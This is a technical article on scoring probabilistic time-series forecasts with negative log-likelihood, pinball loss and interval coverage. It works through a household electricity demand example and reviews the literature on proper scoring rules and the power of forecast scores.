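# Evaluating probabilistic time-series forecasts with log-likelihood, quantile loss and interval coverage

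## What is a full predictive distribution, and how does a test set judge it?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for a future quantity instead of a single number. Weather services, electricity operators, hospitals and banks use these forecasts because their decisions often depend on how likely bad outcomes are. A model's predictive distribution is the distribution it gives for one future value, using only the information available when it makes the forecast.

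If a point forecast is 20 and the outcome is 23, the error is 3. A distribution has no such obvious error, because only one value occurs and nearly every value was possible under the forecast. Testers therefore average a measure over many forecasts and their outcomes. Three measures are common. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on the probability density at the value that occurred. Pinball loss scores individual quantiles, and at the median it equals half the absolute error. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals.

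### One home, one day

*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) uses five years of daily meter readings from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. Most readings lay between 5 and 50 kilowatt-hours (kWh). As an invented example, a model might forecast tomorrow's electricity use in one such home as a normal distribution with a mean of 20 kWh and a standard deviation of 5 kWh.

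The density, p(y), is the height of the bell curve at each possible demand y. It peaks at 20 kWh, where it is about 0.08 per kWh. Probabilities are areas under the curve, not heights. The probability that demand falls between 19 and 21 kWh is about 0.16.

The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(y), is the forecast probability that demand will be y or less. Here F(25) is about 0.84. Inverting the CDF gives the quantiles. The quantile at level τ is the value that, according to the forecast, demand will not exceed with probability τ. This forecast has a 0.1 quantile of 13.6 kWh, a median (the 0.5 quantile) of 20 kWh and a 0.9 quantile of 26.4 kWh. Formally, the τ-quantile is the smallest y for which F(y) is at least τ. This definition still works when the CDF jumps past τ without ever equalling it. The CDF should jump at zero for a home that may be empty or without power, and 90 of the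 70,718 readings from Erbil are exactly zero.

A central interval leaves equal probability below and above it. The 80% central interval runs from the 0.1 quantile to the 0.9 quantile, here 13.6 to 26.4 kWh. In general, the central interval at level 1−α runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1−α/2 quantile.

Neupane found that real household demand has a long upper tail, with single days reaching 178 kWh. With this skew, the mean lies above the median, so a model trained to predict the mean will tend to overshoot the median. The part of a central interval above the median is also usually wider than the part below it.

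### Four forms of output

Current models supply their distributions in different forms. This is especially true of time-series foundation models, which developers pretrain on many series so that users can apply them to new ones without further training. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts these models into four groups by output. The form of the output limits which measures can be used, as Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) also point out in their survey of the field, *Beyond Point Forecasts*.

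| Output | NLL | Pinball loss | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a density | Yes | At any level | Of any interval |
| Probabilities of bins | Yes, after dividing by bin width | At any level, to within a bin | Of any interval, to within a bin |
| Fixed list of quantiles | Only with an added assumption about shape | At the listed levels | Of intervals whose ends are on the list |
| Random samples | Only after smoothing | At any level, but roughly in the tails | Of any interval, but roughly in the tails |

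Lag-Llama is an example of the density form. For each future step it outputs the location, scale and degrees of freedom of a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Everything else about the forecast, such as its quantiles and intervals, can be computed from the distribution's formula. The drawback is that every forecast must come from the same family of curves. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that if the family is normal but the data are skewed or heavy-tailed, the parameter estimates become biased and the intervals unreliable.

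Chronos-T5 divides the range of values into 4,096 bins and gives each a probability, much as a language model gives a probability to each possible next word. Adding up the bin probabilities from the lowest value upward gives the CDF. Assuming probability is spread evenly within each bin, the density is the bin's probability divided by its width. For example, a probability of 0.04 in a bin 0.5 kWh wide gives a density of 0.08 per kWh. Skipping that division would favor models with coarse bins, since a wider bin holds more probability.

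Many recent models, including Chronos-Bolt, TiRex and TimesFM, output only a list of quantiles. TiRex gives nine, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, so the widest central interval it supplies directly is the 80% one. Chronos-2 gives 21. The list determines how much probability lies between neighboring quantiles, but not how that probability is distributed between them or what shape the tails have. As Perez-Diaz and colleagues note, infinitely many distributions fit the same list. If we assume the distribution is Gaussian, two quantiles are enough to recover it (0.1 and 0.9 quantiles of 13.6 and 26.4 kWh give the mean of 20 and standard deviation of 5), but the resulting NLL depends on that assumption as well as on the model's forecast.

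Sundial turns random noise into complete future paths. The share of sampled paths at or below a value estimates the CDF at that value, and sorting the samples gives the quantiles. With 100 samples, the 0.99 quantile depends on only the largest one or two. Computing an NLL requires fitting a smooth density to the samples, so the result depends partly on the smoothing. The paths do, however, capture the dependence between days. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that separate distributions for each step are not enough to answer questions about several steps together, such as the chance that a week's total demand exceeds some limit. NLL, pinball loss and coverage do not test this dependence when applied to each step separately.

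The groups overlap in practice. A model that forecasts one step at a time and feeds each value back in as input has to sample its later steps, even if a formula gives the distribution for each single step. To compare 14 models fairly, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* uses only the nine quantile levels that all of them support.

### Training, validation and test data

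A test means little if the model has had access to the answers, so developers split a series in time order. Shuffling the days at random would let a model learn from Thursday's data before forecasting Wednesday. Developers fit the model on the earliest part, the training data, and use the next part, the validation data, to choose between settings. They use the last part, the test data, only to measure the chosen model's accuracy.

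*Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) shows the routine for one university building. The researchers chose settings on 90 days from November 2023 to February 2024, then held them fixed for a test on the next 57 days. Each day, the models that needed refitting used the previous 365 days of hourly readings and forecast the next 24 hours. The starting point, or forecast origin, then moved forward by a day. The steps forecast from one origin make up a forecast window.

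Several origins are better than one because a single window may be unusual. A test on one cold week in January would make any model that happens to forecast high look better than it is. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) supports moving origins in retail forecasting for the same reason, since they expose a model to seasonal shifts and changes of level. Neupane used 48 weekly origins and forecast 30 days from each for all 38 homes, for a total of 54,720 forecasts.

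For pretrained models, splitting the data by time is not enough. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) traced the data behind 22 such models and found 401 datasets, only 6% of which had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of them. One model's test set is often part of another's training data. Information about the test period can also leak through related series. A model trained on the German stock index's fall in early 2020 has learned something about the American index in the same weeks, even if its training data never included the American one. A clean test therefore needs outcomes from after the end of the pretraining data, or at least a record of what that data contained.

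### What makes a score fair

Let S(P, y) be the penalty for a forecast distribution P when the outcome is y, and let S(P, Q) be the average penalty for P when outcomes really follow the distribution Q. The scoring rule S is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q.

The scoring rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same distribution. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who believes Q cannot expect a better score from reporting a different distribution. An improper rule could give a better score to a forecast that overstates or understates its uncertainty.

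Rewarding a forecaster with the density at the outcome, without taking a logarithm, fails this condition. If outcomes are normal with standard deviation σ, and the forecast is normal with the right mean but standard deviation s, the average reward is 1/√(2π(σ² + s²)). This grows as s shrinks, so the forecaster does best by claiming near certainty, whatever they believe. Taking the logarithm of the density makes the rule strictly proper.

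The idea of a proper scoring rule came from weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces it to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs, and to John McCarthy, who stated the general condition for such a score in 1956. To compare two models, one averages each model's score over the same outcomes and prefers the model with the lower average.

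### How many outcomes are there really?

The reliability of that average depends on how many separate outcomes it covers, and the number of forecasts usually overstates this. Neupane's 48 windows span 359 days, so the 54,720 forecasts cover only 13,642 different house-days, each scored about four times. Those house-days are not independent either. If a family leaves unexpectedly the day after the forecast origin, demand may stay below the forecast for the rest of the window. A cold spell can raise demand in all 38 homes at once.

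Survey statisticians have a simple correction for this, developed for cases such as patients who share a medical practice. Suppose n scores fall into groups of m, any two scores in the same group have correlation ρ, and different groups are independent. Each score then contributes its own variance plus m−1 covariances with the rest of its group, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1+(m−1)ρ. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives this factor as the design effect. Dividing by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would carry as much information:

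effective sample size = n / (1 + (m−1)ρ).

Suppose a test set has 1,000 scored points in 50 windows of 20, and scores within a window have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 points are equivalent to about 149 independent ones. The standard error of the average is therefore about 2.6 times what it would be if all the points were independent. The equivalent number would be 1,000 with no correlation and 50, one for each window, with perfect correlation.

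Longer windows help little. If the correlation stayed at 0.3, no window length would raise the effective size above 50/0.3, or about 167. Doubling the number of windows doubles the effective size to about 299.

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between scores, not between the raw values of the series. In one of the Erbil homes with typical demand, the correlation between daily readings stays near 0.5 for readings up to two weeks apart, but a good model already uses the recent level, so its errors should be less correlated than the readings. The formula is only approximate for time series, because correlation usually fades with distance and windows may overlap. In an extreme case, *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026), neighboring analysis windows share 399 of their 400 days, so the researchers do not count them as separate replications.

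A common solution is to treat each series as the unit of analysis. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a test of Google's TimesFM-3, uses 2,932 overlapping windows from 1,000 monthly series. It averages the errors within each series and compares models on those averages. This works if the series are independent, which is doubtful for homes in one city under the same weather.

### Four forecasters

We never know the true distribution behind real data, so this example uses a known one. Let the outcomes be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). They could represent the home's daily demand, measured as the difference from 20 kWh in units of 5 kWh. Four forecasters each choose a distribution and give it as their forecast every day.

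| Forecaster | Mean | Standard deviation | 80% central interval | The same interval in kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 1 | −1.28 to 1.28 | 13.6 to 26.4 |
| Narrow | 0 | 0.5 | −0.64 to 0.64 | 16.8 to 23.2 |
| Wide | 0 | 2 | −2.56 to 2.56 | 7.2 to 32.8 |
| Shifted | 1 | 1 | −0.28 to 2.28 | 18.6 to 31.4 |

The ideal forecaster predicts the true distribution. The narrow and wide forecasters have the right median but the wrong spread, and the shifted one is wrong only in its center. Because the draws are independent, the 1,000 outcomes have an effective sample size of 1,000.

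## What does negative log-likelihood measure, and when does it mislead?

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the density it gave to the value that occurred:

NLL = −ln p(y).

A lower score is better. If the home uses exactly 20 kWh one day, the narrow forecaster scores 0.23, the best of the four, because a narrow bell curve is tall in the middle. The ideal forecaster scores 0.92. If the home uses 30 kWh the next day, the narrow forecaster scores 8.23 and the ideal one 2.92. Only the average over many days is a fair comparison, and the narrow forecaster has the worst average of the four.

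For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula becomes

NLL = ½ ln(2π) + ln s + (y − m)²/(2s²).

The ln s term penalizes wide forecasts, while the last term penalizes errors and grows with the square of the error measured in forecast standard deviations. When outcomes follow N(0,1), their average squared distance from m is 1 + m², so the expected NLL is 0.919 + ln s + (1 + m²)/(2s²).

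| Forecaster | NLL at 20 kWh | NLL at 30 kWh | Expected NLL | Excess over ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.92 | 2.92 | 1.419 | 0 |
| Wide | 1.61 | 2.11 | 1.737 | 0.318 |
| Shifted | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.919 | 0.500 |
| Narrow | 0.23 | 8.23 | 2.226 | 0.807 |

Forecasting half the true spread raises expected NLL much more than forecasting twice the true spread. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves this asymmetry for the normal distribution and several others, including the exponential and the Laplace. For the Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with extremely heavy tails, the two errors raise NLL equally, and for the inverse gamma, doubling the spread raises it more. Still, anyone who chooses among flawed models by NLL should expect to pick one whose forecasts are too wide more often than not.

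### Distance from the true distribution

The excess over the ideal forecaster is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If outcomes follow a distribution Q with density q, and the forecast P has density p, then

E[−ln p(Y)] − E[−ln q(Y)] = E[ln(q(Y)/p(Y))] = KL(Q‖P),

where E is the average over outcomes Y drawn from Q. This is never negative. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the average of ln(p/q) cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of p/q. That average is the integral of q × (p/q), which is the integral of p, which is at most 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The excess is zero only when p and q are the same, so NLL is strictly proper.

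E[−ln q(Y)] is the entropy of the true distribution, and no forecaster can expect to score below it. Here it is 1.419. For real data nobody knows the entropy, so an average NLL of 1.7 could come from a perfect forecast of a noisy series or a poor forecast of a quiet one. But the entropy cancels when we compare two models on the same outcomes. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) defend the measure on the grounds that the model with the lower expected NLL is closer to the truth in KL divergence, and that the test average estimates this expectation, with sampling error.

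A model's predictions can improve while its estimate of the underlying relationship gets worse. Deshpande and colleagues simulated 100 points from a line with slope 1 and noise that varied along the line, then fitted a model that wrongly assumed constant noise. The correct Bayesian calculation for that model put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. Artificially inflating the uncertainty about the slope widened the predictions, which happened to compensate for the missing noise and improved the test likelihood. The version with the best likelihood put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99. That is harmless for someone who only wants forecasts, but a researcher relying on it to study the relationship could not have ruled out a slope of zero.

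### What a gap of half a nat means

With natural logarithms, NLL is measured in nats. A gap of d nats per point means the better model assigned the outcomes e^d times as much density, on a geometric average. The ideal forecaster's lead of 0.5 over the shifted one is therefore a factor of 1.65 per day. These factors multiply over independent days, so after ten days the typical ratio is about 148 to 1 against the shifted forecaster and about 3,200 to 1 against the narrow one.

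The average has to be geometric because the plain average of p/q can't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. As the derivation of the KL divergence shows, the plain average is 1 for any forecast that assigns probability only to possible outcomes.

Some fields use base-2 logarithms and measure log-likelihood in bits. *Likelihood-based Parameter Estimation and Comparison of Dynamical Cognitive Models* (2016), which compares models of where people look in a picture, uses bits because a difference of one bit is a factor of two in likelihood. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

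### Only the density at the outcome counts

NLL depends only on the forecast's density at the value that occurred, so statisticians call it a local score. Suppose two forecasts assign probabilities to low, medium and high demand tomorrow. The first gives 10%, 70% and 20%, and the second gives 70%, 10% and 20%. If demand is high, both score −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, even though the first put most of its probability on medium, the category next to the outcome, and the second put most of its probability on low.

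This property belongs to the logarithm alone. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software library for testing forecasts, credits José Bernardo with showing in 1979 that no other proper score depends only on the density at the outcome, apart from trivial variations such as multiplying by a constant. (With only two possible outcomes the result does not apply, since the probability of one fixes the probability of the other.)

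The argument for locality is that a forecast should be judged only on the probability or density it gave to the outcome that occurred. A local score also takes little computation, because it needs only that one number from the forecast. Buchweitz and colleagues note that language modeling relies on local scoring almost exclusively, partly because the set of possible texts is too large for scores that need the whole distribution.

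The argument against using a local score is that near misses are often useful. A grid operator who prepared for 28 kWh and got 30 is better off than one who prepared for 10. Buchweitz and colleagues point out that scores derived from an actual decision are often not local. For similar reasons, *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) judges economic forecasts by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which accounts for how far the forecast is from the outcome.

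This objection is stronger for a single day than for a long test. A forecaster who keeps putting 70% on the wrong end leaves little probability for the values that usually occur, so their average score gets worse. Near misses also get some credit under a smooth bell curve, because its density falls off gradually. Locality matters most when the test is short or the forecast is lumpy, as it can be when the probability is split across thousands of separate bins.

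### Forecasts of several steps

A model may also give a joint density for a whole forecast window. The chain rule of probability splits this into one factor per step:

p(y₁, …, yₕ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₕ | y₁, …, yₕ₋₁).

The joint NLL is therefore a sum over steps, where each step's density is conditional on the actual values of the earlier steps. Summing the NLLs of separate per-step forecasts, all made at the forecast origin, gives the same total only if the steps are independent under the model.

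Suppose demand on two consecutive days has a correlation of 0.9, and each day on its own follows N(0,1). A forecaster who gets each day's distribution right but treats the days as independent has an expected joint NLL of 2 × 1.419 = 2.838. One who also models the correlation correctly gets 2.007. The difference is −½ ln(1 − 0.9²) = 0.83 nats, or a factor of 2.3 in likelihood, because knowing the first day's demand reduces the standard deviation of the second day's from 1 to 0.44.

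Summing the per-step scores gives both forecasters 2.838, so this sum does not distinguish them. Users would notice the difference, though, because the correlated forecast puts the chance that the two days together exceed 60 kWh at about 1 in 50, while the independent one puts it at about 1 in 430. Assuming dependence that does not exist is even worse. A forecaster who assumes a correlation of 0.9 when the days are independent loses 3.43 nats.

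The joint NLL is easy to compute for a model that forecasts one step at a time, since the tester can feed it the real values as they come. But with daily data, every term is then a one-day-ahead score. Someone planning 30 days ahead won't have those intermediate values, so the NLL at each step, given only the data available at the forecast origin, is also worth reporting. Testers should also state whether they divided the joint NLL by the number of steps, because 0.83 nats over a two-step window is only 0.42 per step.

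### Outliers and impossible events

An outcome 6 standard deviations from the mean adds 18.9 nats to the negative log-likelihood under N(0,1), as much as 13 ordinary days combined. Under a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, it adds 7.3. In a short test, one such day can decide the ranking. Over 39 ordinary days, the ideal forecaster can expect to build a lead of 12.4 nats over the wide one. A single 6-standard-deviation day then adds 12.8 nats more to the ideal forecaster's total than to the wide one's, which erases the lead.

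Whether this is a fault depends on the outlier. If the home really used 50 kWh, a forecaster who put the chance of that at one in a billion deserves the penalty. If the meter failed, the penalty doesn't reflect the quality of the forecast. Testers should fix their rules for discarding faulty readings before they see any scores, because dropping the worst days afterwards rewards models that give extreme values too little probability.

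The remedy on the modeling side is a distribution with heavier tails. If outcomes follow N(0,1), forecasting with that Student-t raises the average loss by only 0.033 nats per day, so one 6-standard-deviation day in about 350 is enough to offset the increase. Mixing a little of a broad distribution into the forecast also works. With 99% N(0,1) and 1% of a normal distribution five times as wide, the loss is 7.9 nats on the outlier and rises by at most 0.01 nats on an ordinary day.

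Outliers also distort training. Minimizing NLL on the training data is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, and a few extreme values can widen the fitted spread. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) warns that the resulting forecasts may be too wide on ordinary days. *MVG-CRPS* (2024) proposes a training loss based on the CRPS to reduce sensitivity to outliers.

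A forecast that gives zero density to what happens has an infinite NLL, which makes the average infinite however good the other forecasts are. Buchweitz and colleagues summarize the dispute over this property. Supporters think it makes forecasters consider every possible event carefully. Critics reply that very small probabilities are hard to assess, and that forecasters will pick them arbitrarily just to avoid an infinite loss. The critics have a point about the size of such probabilities. If one model assigns an event a probability of one in a million and another assigns it one in a billion, their losses differ by 6.9 nats when the event happens, and few test sets could show which probability was more accurate.

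Averaging NLL over only the extreme days is not a proper score, because a forecaster who predicted extreme demand every day would win. For people who care mostly about extremes, scoringrules describes the censored likelihood score instead. When demand is above a chosen threshold, the score is the usual −ln p(y). When demand is below it, the score is minus the logarithm of the total probability the forecaster gave to staying below, so false alarms still worsen the score.

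### Units

Multiplying the data by c spreads the same probability over c times the width, so the density falls by a factor of c and the NLL rises by ln c. The ideal forecaster's NLL is 1.419 in units of 5 kWh, 3.028 in kWh and −3.880 in megawatt-hours, so a negative NLL is not unusual.

Percentage improvements in NLL are meaningless for the same reason. The ideal forecaster's NLL is 18% lower than the wide one's when demand is measured in units of 5 kWh and 10% lower when it is measured in kWh, but the difference is 0.318 nats in both cases. It is better to report differences in nats between models scored on the same data in the same units. If a model forecasts the logarithm of demand, adding ln y to its NLL for each observed demand y first converts it to the NLL for demand itself.

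Many researchers standardize each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which provides a baseline for NLL. If the test data keep that mean and standard deviation, a forecaster who ignores all inputs and always gives N(0,1) scores 1.419, whatever the shape of their distribution. Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, report NLL on standardized data for five kinds of model, averaged over seven datasets. Four scored between 0.81 and 0.90. The fifth, an ordinary network with fixed weights, scored 1.353, only slightly better than the baseline, although its mean squared error of 0.41 was close to the others'. Its NLL also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.42. A small number of badly overconfident forecasts would produce this pattern.

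### Repeated values

NLL can mislead when exact values repeat, because a density can be arbitrarily high over a narrow enough interval. Suppose a shop sells none of a product on half of all days, and a model puts half its probability in a narrow spike at zero. Making the spike ten times narrower lowers the NLL by 2.3 nats on the zero days and by 1.15 nats on average over all days, and this can be repeated without limit. Spikes one thousandth and one millionth of a unit wide give the same forecast for any practical purpose, but the narrower one has an average NLL 3.45 nats lower.

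The Erbil meters rarely read exactly zero, so the same trick gains just 0.003 nats per tenfold narrowing. The problem grows with the share of repeated values. It also affects whole-number data such as sales counts, where a flexible model can place a spike on every integer. The literature review *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* describes this as an obstacle even to training such models by likelihood.

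One remedy is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to whole-number data before scoring. The average log density over each unit-wide cell then cannot exceed the logarithm of the cell's total probability, so the NLL cannot fall below zero. According to the review, this requires knowing in advance that the series is discrete, and the noise loses some precision. Another option is a model that outputs bin probabilities, such as C2FAR, which chooses a coarse bin and then finer bins within it.

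For data that are continuous apart from some exact zeros, the cleanest fix is for each model to output the probability that the value is exactly zero and a density for the other values. The score on a day with a zero is then the negative logarithm of that probability, which cannot go below 0, and other days get the usual score. The models' scores are comparable only if they all use this split.

### Models without a density

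To compute an NLL from samples, testers have to assume a shape for the distribution between the samples, as scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* notes. They usually use a kernel density estimate, which replaces each sample with a small bell curve and averages the curves. The tester chooses the curves' width, and *A Dimension-Reduced Multivariate Spatial Model for Extreme Events* (2025) warns that the score can be very sensitive to this width when the outcome lies in the tails.

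An NLL estimated from samples can depend heavily on the width of the bell curves used to smooth them. Suppose a model draws 100 samples from N(0,1), the largest is 2.5, and the outcome is 3.5. If each sample is replaced by a bell curve with standard deviation 0.4, close to what a common rule of thumb gives, the NLL is about 7.7, counting only the curve nearest the outcome. With the same samples and a standard deviation of 0.2, it is about 16.4. The NLL under the true density is 7.0.

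Lists of quantiles have a similar problem beyond the last level. Suppose a model's nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, match those of N(0,1) exactly, and the outcome is 4. The NLL is 8.9 if the tester completes the distribution with a normal tail, and 6.5 with an exponential tail that starts at the 0.9 quantile without a jump in density. Nothing in the model's output favors either tail. Scoring only which of the ten intervals the outcome fell in doesn't help, because every interval has probability 0.1 and the score is always ln 10.

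Researchers sometimes make an avoidable assumption when computing NLL. Toure and colleagues draw 100 predictions from their model for each future value, each with its own mean and standard deviation, then compute NLL as if the combined forecast were a single normal distribution with the same total variance. If each draw is itself a normal distribution, they could have computed the mixture's NLL directly by averaging the 100 densities at the outcome and taking the negative log. When a model provides no density, it is better to score its quantiles or samples with a measure designed for them, or at least to show that the ranking of models stays the same with a different smoothing width or tail.

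### How much better is NLL at detecting errors?

Given these drawbacks, testers might use another proper score instead. The most systematic study of what they would lose is *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023), which measured how often different scores could distinguish a flawed forecast from the true distribution in a test of realistic length.

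They built 19 test cases from known distributions. In each, the forecast had one defect, such as a wrong mean, a wrong spread, missing correlations or an extra peak. For each score, they computed the difference between the flawed forecast's score and the true forecast's score on the same outcome, and repeated this 1,000 times to find the mean and variance of the difference. From these they calculated the score's power, which is the probability that a test at the 5% significance level would detect the defect. Their main results assume 30 independent forecast windows. They set the size of each defect so that NLL had a power of exactly 0.8, which is the baseline for comparing the other scores.

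The same calculation for the running example shows that a larger expected penalty can take longer to detect. NLL reaches a power of 0.8 against the wide forecaster in about 18 days, the shifted one in 25 and the narrow one in 43. The narrow forecaster takes the longest, despite having the worst expected score, because its daily scores vary the most.

Marcotte and colleagues compared NLL with the CRPS averaged over the forecast values, the energy score (an extension of the CRPS to several values at once), the variogram score (which looks at differences between pairs of values) and the Dawid–Sebastiani score (which uses only means and covariances). None was a good substitute across all the cases:

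- For wrong means, the CRPS and the energy score matched NLL with up to 32 forecast values and at least 1,024 samples from the model. With fewer samples than forecast values, their power fell below 0.2, and they would have needed about 300 windows to catch up.
- For missing correlations, only the Dawid–Sebastiani score ever reached 0.8, and only with 32 values and 16,384 samples. The energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of windows.
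- For wrong skewness, the CRPS reached about 0.2 at best, and the energy score did little better than chance.

In a more realistic test, they also fitted a forecasting model to data from solar power plants and treated the fitted model as the truth. They then distorted its forecasts in ways that would lose money for someone selling the electricity. The test used 30 windows of 9,864 values each, and 100 samples.

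| Damage to the forecast | Lost profit | NLL | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

A score with no information would have a power of 0.05. The CRPS could not detect errors in the correlations because it scores each value separately. The variogram score barely detected the most damaging error, a constant added to every value, because it uses only the differences between values, which the constant leaves unchanged.

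NLL's advantage in this study comes partly from the study's design. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that the likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions, and in this study one of the two was always the true distribution. NLL also used the exact densities, while the other scores used samples. In practice both models are usually wrong, and the lemma then gives no guarantee about which one NLL will prefer. The study's warning about small tests is stronger. Marcotte and colleagues found that researchers commonly used just 7 windows of a well-known electricity dataset with 5,790 time points. They recommended using many more windows and more samples.

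Later work builds on these findings but has not settled the matter. *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) cites the study when choosing its measures and reports NLL alongside the energy, variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores. *Scoring rule nets* (2024) proposes a variant of the CRPS designed to detect wrong correlations better than the energy score. For some distributions, this variant is also less sensitive to outliers than NLL. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) uses the energy, variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores as alternatives to NLL, and describes the sensitivity of such scores to different kinds of error as an open research question.

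## What does L1 loss on a quantile measure?

L1 loss is the absolute difference between a single-number forecast and the outcome. Its average over a test set is the mean absolute error (MAE). Applying L1 loss to a predictive distribution requires reducing the distribution to one number, usually a quantile. If that number is the median, L1 loss is a fair score for the center of the distribution. For any other quantile, it rewards wrong forecasts, and pinball loss is the appropriate score.

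### Why the median minimizes absolute error

Suppose outcomes have the CDF F and the forecast is q. Raising the forecast by a tiny amount moves it away from the outcomes below q, which have probability F(q), and toward the outcomes above q, which have probability 1 − F(q). The expected absolute error therefore changes at the rate

F(q) − (1 − F(q)) = 2F(q) − 1.

The derivative of the expected error with respect to q is negative while F(q) is below one half and positive once F(q) is above it, so the expected error falls until q reaches the median and rises after that.

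Suppose a home uses 14, 18, 20, 23 and 45 kWh on five days. A constant forecast of 20, the median, has a total absolute error of 36 kWh. A forecast of 24, the mean, has a total of 42 kWh. If the last day's demand had been 100 kWh, a constant forecast of 20 would still minimize the total absolute error.

### Pinball loss

Pinball loss gives different weights to forecasts that are too low and too high. For a forecast q of the τ-quantile and an outcome y, it is

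τ(y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

The ideal forecaster's 0.9 quantile is 26.4 kWh. If demand is 30 kWh, the pinball loss is 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. If demand is 20 kWh, the loss is 0.1 × 6.4 = 0.64, even though the forecast misses by more. At the median both weights are one half, so pinball loss is half the absolute error.

The earlier argument still works with these weights. Raising q slightly adds to the loss at the rate 1 − τ when the outcome is below q and reduces it at the rate τ when the outcome is above. The expected loss changes at the rate

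(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ,

which switches from negative to positive at the τ-quantile. The τ-quantile therefore minimizes expected pinball loss.

The expected pinball loss is fairly flat near its minimum. If the ideal forecaster gave 25.4 or 27.4 kWh instead of 26.4, its expected loss would rise by about 2%, from 0.88 to 0.89 or 0.90 kWh. A small percentage difference in pinball loss can therefore correspond to a noticeable error in the quantile.

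Some researchers double the quantile loss so that it equals the absolute error at the median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues do this in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021), but they note that a 2014 energy forecasting competition averaged the losses without doubling them.

### Matching the forecast to the loss

A forecaster asked only for a "best" number has to guess what the tester means by best. To avoid this, Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, recommends that the tester either announce the loss in advance or ask for a particular summary of the distribution and score it with a loss that it minimizes in expectation. The mean minimizes expected squared error, the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the τ-quantile minimizes expected pinball loss at level τ.

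Absolute error favors the median, so a well-informed forecaster who gives the mean can score worse than an uninformed one. Gneiting showed this by simulating 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. The values were squares of a normally distributed variable, so their distribution had a long upper tail. One forecaster knew the true distribution each day and gave its mean, while another always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but a slightly higher absolute error, 0.97 against 0.96. A forecaster with the same information who gave the median, 0.455 times the mean, had an absolute error of 0.86.

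The informed forecaster lost because the tester scored a mean with absolute error, which the median minimizes in expectation. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) avoids this problem by using the mean of its model's samples for root mean squared error and their median for a scaled absolute error.

The median does not generally minimize the expected mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the outcome. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) calculates that, for one skewed distribution with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is 0.693. Scoring medians by MAPE therefore favors models whose medians are too low. MAPE is also undefined when the outcome is zero, as it sometimes was in the Erbil homes.

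Gneiting shows that a tester can apply any increasing function to both the forecast and the outcome before computing pinball loss, and the τ-quantile will still be the best forecast. For instance, a tester can score the logarithm of demand, because the logarithm of the 0.9 quantile of demand is the 0.9 quantile of its logarithm. Squared error lacks this flexibility because the logarithm of the mean is generally not the mean of the logarithm.

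However, quantiles generally can't be added the way means can. Suppose two homes have independent demand and the ideal forecaster's distribution is right for each. Their 0.9 quantiles add up to 52.8 kWh, but the 0.9 quantile of their total demand is 49.1 kWh. When the data are skewed, medians may not add up to the median of the total either. In the 2022 paper's example, the medians of two independent series add up to 3.356, while the median of their sum is 3.672. To score forecasts of a city's total demand, testers need quantiles of the total, which they cannot get by adding the quantiles for each home.

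### Plain absolute error on the 0.9 quantile

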